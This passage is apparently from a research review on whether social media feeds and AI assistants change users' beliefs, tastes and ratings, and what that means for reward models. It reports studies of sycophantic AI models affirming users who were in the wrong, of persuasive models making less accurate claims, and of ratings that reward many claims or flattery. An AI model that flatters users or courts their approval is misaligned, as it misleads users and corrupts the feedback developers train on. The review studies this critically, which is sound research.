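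For example, suppose 8 per cent of a woman's feed is toxic and this matches her taste, so 8 per cent of what she shares is toxic as well. Random posts then reduce the toxic share of her feed to 4 per cent.

| Weight on the feed (θ) | Toxic share of what she passes on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% |
| 0.16 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 4.0% |

Kalra concludes that people's online behaviour is hard to change and depends mainly on their existing tastes. The estimate is good evidence that sharing responds slowly, but weaker evidence that preferences are stable, because the model assumes they are. It infers each user's tastes, p, from what they shared before the experiment and keeps p fixed. If a month of random posts had slightly changed a user's tastes, the change would have appeared in the estimate of θ.

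The model assumes that, when the experiment starts, a user's personalised feed contains exactly the share of toxic posts she wants. The feed might match her taste because the algorithm learned what she liked, or because she came to like what it showed her. The data at the start would be the same in both cases, and her response afterwards might be equally slow. A low elasticity over one month therefore can't rule out that the feed shaped her taste over several years.

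The summary of a talk on the same research, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), repeats the 27 per cent fall in exposure. It attributes the fall mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts spending less time on the platform. This makes the result look even less like a change of attitude, since much of the fall came from people leaving for other sites.

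### Filtering hostile and toxic posts

Two other experiments left the platforms' algorithms running but had participants install browser extensions that rearranged or hid posts as they loaded. This meant the researchers did not need the platforms' permission.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find political posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, each with its own comparison group. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them. Participants used X normally for three days, and the feed changes then ran for seven days.

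The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals about three years of the long-run change in American attitudes. Most participants said the extension had not affected their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

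In the extension experiment, removing content had as much effect as adding it, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found an asymmetry. One would expect this difference if switching off the algorithmic feed did nothing because of the accounts users followed. A chronological feed still shows a user posts from every activist she follows, but the extension pushed hostile posts down whoever had written them.

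The two experiments also measured different things. A feeling that changes within a week may change back as quickly. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions in the final survey. They did not test whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the following day.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, they hid toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of the users, chosen at random, without telling them when the hiding began. This removed 7 per cent of what these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity of the text by 73 per cent. These users spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook and 22 per cent more time on other, mostly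 similar sites.

What users wrote also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe this as evidence that toxicity is contagious. The effect looks larger than the one Kalra found, but writing a comment is different from forwarding a post. Users may also write more politely because they see fewer insults to answer in kind and have less to be angry about, even if they would react to an insult exactly as before.

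People used Facebook less when it was less toxic, but an engineer who concluded from this that they like toxicity could be wrong. Someone may click on a hateful post out of curiosity and still prefer a feed without it. The researchers also ran a separate survey with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some sign that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. Merely profane posts had no such effect.

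### How small an effect each experiment could detect

An experiment that finds no effect is evidence only against effects large enough for it to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. The last column below applies this rule to the published results of Gauthier and colleagues and of Piccardi and colleagues. The other figures in that column are limits or effects that researchers have reported.

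| Experiment | Change | Length of change | Main result | Smallest effect it could detect or rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Political views moved by 0.12 standard deviations | About 0.12 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No clear change in views | About 0.06 standard deviations |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | No clear change in attitudes | About 0.03 standard deviations, for hostility between parties |
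| Kalra | Random posts | 11 months | No difference in attitudes | 5 percentage points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Feelings 2.1 degrees warmer | About 3 degrees |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 7 days | Feelings 2.5 degrees colder | About 3 degrees |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | 6 weeks | Users' own posts 25 to 30% less toxic | 0.05 standard deviations or less, for use of the platforms |

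The figure for Guess and colleagues comes from *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* by Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter. He calculates that the Meta experiments rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations on hostility between parties. They are therefore the most sensitive of these studies, and a small sample is unlikely to explain why they found no effect.

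The positive results are less secure. Piccardi and colleagues planned their study to detect effects of about 2 degrees, but the final survey was less precise than planned. When a statistically significant effect is smaller than an experiment could reliably detect, the estimate is probably too large because of chance. The warmer and colder feelings are probably real, because the researchers found similar effects in short surveys within the feed, but the changes may be smaller than 2 degrees. The effect of switching on X's algorithm is also near the limit of what that experiment could detect.

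### Years of exposure, and people with nothing to compare

Small effects over a few weeks are compatible with large effects over many years. Cunningham notes that hostility between American parties has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, while the Meta experiments made modest, short-lived changes to individual users' feeds. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, too small to detect in these experiments, would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6. Cunningham still doubts that social media explains most of the growth in hostility, because that growth began about 20 years before social media and similar countries have not had the same increase.

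The length of an experiment matters because people's responses can build on one another. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports that use of Facebook and Instagram fell more in the Meta experiments than its author had expected. The commentary suggests that people with chronological feeds logged in less and so posted less, which brought them fewer likes and comments and even less reason to log in. A one-week test would miss most of such a process, and habits that form slowly would be just as hard to detect.

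These experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, people who write posts would learn what the new algorithm promotes and write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta research. Friends' feeds would change too, and a person's views may depend on what her friends have read as much as on her own feed. Comparing two groups of users within one platform can't measure effects that reach both groups.

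None of the experiments recruited people who were new to algorithmic feeds. Even the X users who had chosen the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one, since it was the default. An adult who joined Facebook in 2008 already had political opinions and tastes in entertainment before an algorithm started selecting posts for her. Someone who joins TikTok at 13 may form many of her tastes while using it, so researchers have no earlier record of those tastes to compare with later ones. A platform could give randomly chosen new members an unranked feed for several years, but their classmates would still be watching and talking about what the algorithm had selected.

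## What AI assistants do to users' opinions and approval

A social media feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see. An AI assistant also argues with them, advises them and comments on what they have done. Users can rate its replies, and developers may train the next version on those ratings. If talking to an assistant changes how people judge its replies, the ratings partly reflect the assistant's own influence.

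### Three reasons for a changed rating

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant what to do. One reply advises her to apologise, and another assures her that she did nothing wrong. Let v be how much she wants to make up with her sister, d how much she thinks an apology would raise the chance of making up, and k the weight she gives to being comforted when she rates a reply. Her score for the advice minus her score for the reassurance is vd − k, so she prefers the advice with probability σ(vd − k).

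| What has changed | v | d | k | Gap | Chance she prefers the advice to apologise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Her belief: she no longer thinks an apology would help | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| Her standard of approval: comfort counts for more when she rates | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Her preference: she no longer wants to make up | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

"Belief" here means an opinion about the world, which counts as information under the feedback rule. A standard of approval is the set of criteria a person uses to rate replies. It can change while her wishes stay the same, for example if months of praise lead her to judge answers by their warmth.

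A reward model fitted to her original choices may predict her new ratings badly and still be a good guide to what she wants, as with the listener who stopped pressing the like button. If her new belief is false, or if only her standard has changed, the old model favours the reply more likely to reunite her with her sister, and retraining on her new ratings would make the assistant worse for her. If her new belief is true, the new ratings are the better guide. The fixed quantity that the reward model is supposed to estimate disappears only if her preference has changed.

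It is not always clear what counts as a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. The woman may still want the same relationship with her sister, so her decision not to apologise is weak evidence that her preferences have changed.

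### Political arguments and how long they last

Researchers have measured assistants' effect on opinions most thoroughly in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

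The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. The first experiment used an earlier version of GPT-4o, and 36 to 42 per cent of that version's effect remained a month later.

The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them information. An instruction to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But telling the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent.

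*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same political statements five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect months later | Range of uncertainty for the later effect |
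|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14 per cent of the AI models' effect remained after ten months. If 40 per cent had survived each month, as in the first month of the earlier study, only about 0.01 per cent would have remained. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts. The lasting part also makes it less likely that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

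These are probably changes in belief. Someone who hears that rent control reduces housebuilding may stop supporting it while caring about tenants as much as before. Neither study measured people's values separately, so their values may have changed, but the importance of factual claims makes that explanation less likely.

Another experiment in the 2026 study supports the same conclusion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model about the charity gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. Professional canvassers raised donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI model's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If they had given people a lasting taste for giving, some effect should have remained.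 The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve, so it may simply have convinced people that this gift would do some good.

In both studies, the models' task was to persuade paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would hold long, demanding political conversations with an AI system outside a survey. An ordinary assistant may have a smaller effect per conversation, though some people talk to one every day.

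### Ratings that reward a flood of claims

The 2026 study also shows that persuasion and approval can go together. In one condition, the researchers made the AI models write at the speed and length of a human debater. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned also fell, each by about 12 points out of 100.

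Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their suspicion that the other party had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for making many claims, accurate or not.

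This would be a problem even if assistants never changed anyone. The participants may have had a stable wish for accurate information but been unable to tell whether they were getting it. Their ratings would then be a poor measure of that wish from the start.

### Text that people write with an assistant

An assistant can also promote an opinion that nobody asked for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which opinionated language models shifted the opinions people expressed when writing with the models' help.

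Text written with a model's suggestions is an unreliable record of what the writer thinks, because writers may accept a suggested sentence to save effort. If a developer treats accepted suggestions as evidence of what users want to say, some of the opinions it records will come from the model. This could happen without any change in the writer's beliefs, let alone her preferences. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that writing with such models also affects users' views, which would be a change in belief like those in the political experiments.

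### Flattery and the wish to apologise

People's approval of an assistant matters more directly for reward models than their politics does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with these writers 51 per cent of the time on average.

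The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of a supportive model compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

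| Outcome | Imagined conflict, with replies in different tones | Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a human or an AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rates the replies as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends. They also trusted the supportive model more, and some called it objective or honest. Participants rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but the label made no clear difference to how much the reply changed their judgement of the conflict. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a reply had little influence.

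It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the live chats had no neutral comparison. According to the 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Suppose that, without a chat, users would on average have rated themselves 4 out of 7 for being in the right. A one-point gap between the groups could mean that praise raised one group to 5, that criticism lowered the other to 3, or some of each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

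In the live chats, moreover, nobody knew who had been at fault. The critical model condemned everyone, so people who had done nothing wrong had good reason to rate it badly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people prefer bad advice when it supports them, because forum users had already judged those cases.

The main change was that participants became surer they were right, and people who think they are right see less need to apologise. Participants may have cared about the other person as much as before. The supportive replies mentioned that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

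The two groups rated different replies, so the higher ratings could come from a fixed liking for agreement and do not show that anyone's standard of approval had changed. In the example of the two sisters, k may have been large from the start. To detect a change in k, researchers would have to let people use a flattering assistant for a while, then have them and a comparison group rate the same replies.

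A change in a user's beliefs could still affect her later ratings indirectly. If a reply convinces her that she was right, she will probably find later supportive replies more accurate and critical ones less so. Developers would then see a stronger preference for supportive replies in her ratings, even though it came from an opinion that the earlier reply had given her.

The tests of commercial models ran from March to August 2025, and assistants have changed a good deal since then. The version of GPT-4o tested also predates the 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew after complaints of flattery. The 49 per cent figure may therefore be out of date, but the experiments on people do not depend on it.

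### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in everyday use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

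Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they appeared to have acted or judged against their own values.

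This difference suggests that approval depends on whether people have noticed a problem. A man who has accepted a conspiracy theory thinks Claude helped him discover the truth. A woman who regrets sending her partner a message that Claude wrote knows that something went wrong. But the method partly explains the low ratings in the second case, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret.

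The woman who regrets her message may still want what she wanted when she sent it. She might have given the draft a thumbs-up when she read it and a thumbs-down after her partner replied, because by then she had seen its effect. A reward model trained only on the first rating would learn how good the draft looked to her. Asking her later would measure the same preference better.

The data can't show that the risky replies caused the approval. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who believe someone is persecuting them might approve of any patient listener. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant, in which case their approval reflects a real preference.

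The researchers tested separately whether this approval carries over into a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the reward model gave higher scores to replies that encouraged deference, their share of the chosen replies should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. This reward model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so one trained on thumbs-up ratings alone might behave differently.

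### A rise that may not come from changed users

Among rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One would expect such a rise if Claude were gradually making its users more dependent, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause. They mention other possible explanations, including new models, users' greater openness about personal problems and a change in who leaves ratings.

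A change in who leaves ratings could have a large effect on its own. Suppose users submit 1,000 ratings a month, of which 500 are complaints about simple errors and 20 (2 per cent) concern risky conversations. If the model improves and the complaints fall to 100, the total falls to 600 and the risky share rises to 3.3 per cent, even though neither the users nor the number of risky conversations has changed.

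People also choose which assistant to use. If users who want frank advice leave a flattering assistant, its average ratings will rise because the remaining users like flattery. This could well happen, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the supportive model. A developer comparing this year's ratings with last year's would need to follow the same people to rule out this effect.

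### Systems that learn from the people they influence

An assistant's influence on users may return to the assistant when developers train a new version on what those users write and rate. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite laboratory experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which interaction between people and AI systems amplified biases. Those experiments concerned perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so they are evidence about people's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks such as sorting images into two categories are unlike ordinary use of a chatbot.

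Qiu and colleagues explain how a loop could make a whole population confident of something false. In their model, n users and an AI system all estimate the same unknown number. Users give the system's estimate a weight of b when they form their own, and the system gives each user's estimate a weight of a when it learns from them. Suppose the system becomes one unit more confident of its estimate. Each user then becomes b units more confident, and the system, learning from all n users, gains another

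n × a × b

units. The users treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. If nab is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new evidence eventually corrects any error. If it is more than 1, the echoes grow and everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users and weights of 0.1 in both directions, nab is exactly 1.

A product with millions of users would not necessarily pass this threshold, because the weights would probably change. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger. The model also concerns a question with a true answer, so it describes a change in people's beliefs rather than their preferences.

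They looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a mirror site for ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how varied these were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model.

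Qiu and colleagues also compared the heaviest 1 per cent of users with their own earlier behaviour. Variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not. They call the evidence preliminary.

Even if the decline were certain, it would be hard to interpret. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. People may also bring it different tasks because they have learned what it does well. Someone who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may think and care about religion as much as ever. The WildChat results measure what people type, not whether their beliefs, standards or preferences have changed.

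### Months of use

Few experiments have followed people who use an assistant regularly. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. These results are a reason not to treat continued use as proof that an assistant is good for someone, but we can't tell from them whether users' tastes or standards have changed.

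The follow-up on political opinions covers the longest period of any of these experiments, but it measures the remaining effect of one or a few conversations. Someone who consults an assistant every day may be influenced in the same way again before the last effect has faded. The effects might add up, or the person might get used to the assistant's arguments and praise and discount them.

To test whether an assistant changes users' standards of approval, an experiment could randomly assign new users a flattering or a frank assistant for several months. Both groups would then rate the same replies to other people's problems. Because the problems would be unfamiliar, opinions that users had formed about their own lives from talking to the assistant would have little effect on the ratings. If the group with the flattering assistant still preferred more flattering replies than the other group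 did, its standard of approval would probably have changed. Researchers could then ask these users what kind of advice they would want for a decision that mattered to them. If they still wanted frank advice, the assistant would have changed their ratings without changing their preference.

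## Whether stable preferences lie beneath changing tastes

The structural answer to the Lucas critique requires something that stays the same when the system changes. The experiments on feeds and assistants do not settle whether preferences do, because most of the shifts they measured could be changes in beliefs, options or habits rather than in preferences. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977) that apparent changes in taste can generally be explained in similar ways.

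### Skill and craving in place of taste

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by looking for changes in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. As a beginner gains experience, the time she needs for each unit falls from an hour to half an hour, so she chooses to have more units. If she goes from three units a week to eight, her listening rises from three hours to four. She values appreciation exactly as before, but her greater skill, which Stigler and Becker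 call consumption capital, makes it look as if she has acquired a taste for music.

Heroin works the other way, because past use makes each dose less effective. A user who wants ten units of euphoria a week takes two doses when each gives five units. Once each dose gives only two, he may settle for eight units and take four doses. His heroin use has doubled and his euphoria has fallen, but his taste for euphoria has not changed.

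Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of knowledge, true or false, about what a product will do for the buyer. They treat habit as a way to save the time and effort of making a fresh decision. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later organised the theory around two stocks of capital, one built from a person's past experience and the other from social influences.

The theory also fits the woman whose feed has shown her celebrity news for months. She now knows who the people are, so each story means more to her. If an engineer could measure that knowledge, a model that treats her tastes as fixed might still predict what she would click on in a different feed.

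Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. It predicts that a tax will reduce use only slightly where past use dulls the effect, as with heroin, and much more where past use builds skill. It also predicts that older people will adapt less than younger ones to a lasting change, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills, but someone who thinks tastes harden with age would predict the same.

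### A habit over two periods

A simple model shows how demand can change while every parameter stays fixed. Let x be the hours a day that a woman spends on an app, and s her stock of past use. An extra hour is worth

2 + 0.5s − x

dollars to her. The 2 reflects how much she likes the app, 0.5 is the strength of her habit, and each further hour is worth less than the one before. She stops when an extra hour is worth no more than its price p, so x = 2 + 0.5s − p. Half of the old stock and half of the latest use carry over, which makes the next period's stock 0.5(s + x). She gives no thought to how today's use will affect her later.

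| Situation | Use in period 1 | Stock at start of period 2 | Use in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app is free in both periods | 2 hours | 1 | 2.5 hours |
| The app costs $1 an hour in period 1, then nothing | 1 hour | 0.5 | 2.25 hours |
| The app is unavailable in period 1, then free | 0 hours | 0 | 2 hours |

In period 2 the woman faces the same app at the same price in every row, but her use differs by up to half an hour. If the app stays free, her use gradually rises to four hours a day, whereas a reduced-form model fitted to period 1 would predict that it stays at two.

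When the app is free in period 2, her use is 2 plus a quarter of her use in period 1. One analyst may say that her taste is fixed and her habit has grown, and another that each hour of use makes her like the app more. Both would predict the same use. The idea of a stock adds something only if researchers can measure the stock separately or if it follows rules that a changing taste need not follow. Researchers can observe one such stock in the accounts that X users kept following after they switched the algorithm off.

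### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated a habit model from an experiment with 1,933 American adults in 2020. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used on their phones for an average of 153 minutes a day.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random 60 per cent a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day.

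| Treatment | Period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The three weeks of payment | −56 minutes |
| Payment | The next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Payment | The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits | Average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes |

Participants went on using the apps less after the payment ended, as one would expect if use is a habit. The limits are evidence of a self-control problem, meaning people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that would have cut into their earlier use and still had them in place in the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool.

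Allcott and colleagues therefore added temptation to the habit model, meaning the extra value a person puts on an hour of use at the time but not beforehand. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, and the limits cut it by 24 minutes in their first three weeks. If the limits remove all temptation and demand is a straight line, temptation is worth 24/56 of $2.50, or about $1.09 an hour.

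The structural model adds a long-run estimate that the raw results do not contain. If a person permanently uses the apps one minute less a day, her stock of past use falls, which by the published estimates eventually reduces her daily use by another 0.49 minutes. That reduction leads to a further reduction of 0.24 minutes, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.49), or nearly 2 minutes. Removing temptation would therefore reduce use by 48 minutes a day in the long run, rather than 24. The finding that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use comes from this long-run estimate.

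The experiment gives a reason to doubt the doubling. Under the same estimates, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three, as habits weakened. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. In either case, a model estimated largely from one intervention mispredicted how the effect of another would change over time, even though both involved the same apps in the same months.

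The results also count against the foresight that Stigler and Becker attribute to consumers. Participants learned of the payment three weeks before it began. If they had taken full account of their habits, they would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day in advance to make the later reduction easier. They cut it by an estimated 2 minutes or so. Yet they correctly predicted in surveys that the payment would have a lasting effect, so they seem to have understood their habits without acting on that knowledge.

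In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems, but they warn that platforms have changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos. The amount of use due to self-control problems also varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

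The experiment does not show what the habit stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues mention learning, connections with friends, and cues that trigger automatic behaviour. A redesign that removed notifications might weaken the cues but leave friendships as they were, so a prediction of its effect based on a single number for habit could be wrong.

The 31 per cent counts as excess use only if a person is a better judge when planning her week than when holding her phone. Many people would agree that she is, but this is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

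### Preferences that people learn from institutions

The economist Samuel Bowles takes the opposite view to Stigler and Becker. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), he argues that markets, workplaces and schools shape people's values as well as their incentives. To tell these effects apart, he asks whether the new behaviour continues where the original rules no longer apply.

One of his examples is an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which groups of five decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Under the standard rules, each person did best by contributing nothing. Other groups played under modified rules that made the largest contribution the most profitable choice. After eight rounds, everyone played seven more under the standard rules. Among groups that had been free to talk, those that had played the modified game now contributed less, and their answers to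 a questionnaire showed less concern for fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that players never faced an ethical dilemma under the modified rules, so they learned little about dealing with one.

Bowles also cites the sociologist Melvin Kohn and colleagues, who surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who had more freedom to direct their own work also valued self-direction more in raising their children. Independent-minded men may choose such jobs, but studies that followed people over time found that jobs also affected personality.

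Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. He adds that nobody knows how long such traits last once people leave the environment that produced them.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Bowles defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, including habits and addictions. Stigler and Becker would class habits and addictions as stocks. They could say that a man who directs his own work becomes skilled at it, learns that independence is rewarded, and teaches his children accordingly. Kohn's data do not rule out this explanation.

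The choice of words matters more when someone asks whether a change was good for people. If the man's underlying tastes are fixed, an economist can use them to compare his life before and after the new job. If the job changed what he values, the change may be good by one set of preferences and bad by the other, with no deeper taste to decide between them. Bowles concludes that economists who ignore such changes can neither predict a policy's effects accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

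### Values, context and the role of an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are basic enough to be the target for AI systems. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides.

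A woman choosing between a quiet hotel and a cheap one may prefer the quiet one before a job interview and the cheap one on holiday, even though she values quiet and money as much as ever. A reward model trained on her choices before interviews would learn which hotel she chose but not why, and would probably choose the wrong one for her holiday. Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Giving each option a single score either ranks one above the other or makes them equal, and both results may be wrong.

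People can revise their values through reflection or deliberate effort, and values can also drift. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. This approach does not help when she has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones.

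Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

This proposal reduces the need for a fixed preference, because people can set a standard and revise it openly, but it doesn't remove Lucas's problem. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant still has to learn what each user wants to help her. Developers who learn the standards from ratings also depend on raters, who may change their idea of a helpful answer as they use assistants themselves.

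### Each fixed layer rests on another assumption

These theories respond to a quantity that moves by looking for another beneath it. The table gives some examples.

| What changed | What might explain it | Why the explanation might change too |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Enjoyment and expectations | Months of exposure alter enjoyment |
| Enjoyment | A fixed taste and a stock of habit or skill | A new design makes habits stronger |
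| Preferences between options | Values weighed according to context | People revise their values |
| Willingness to take risks | A fixed attitude to risk | Experience of risk alters the attitude |

The last row comes from *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, which models people's attitudes to risk as a product of their exposure to market risks.

Any of these explanations may be correct. But finding that one layer changes with policy is not evidence that the next is policy-invariant, and data from a single regime cannot provide that evidence. Suppose that the strength of habit in the two-period example is 0.5 under the app's present design but would be 0.75 if the app switched to an endless stream of short videos. An engineer with unlimited data on the present design, including experiments with prices, would estimate 0.5 correctly but would wrongly predict that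 use of the new design will settle at four hours a day instead of eight.

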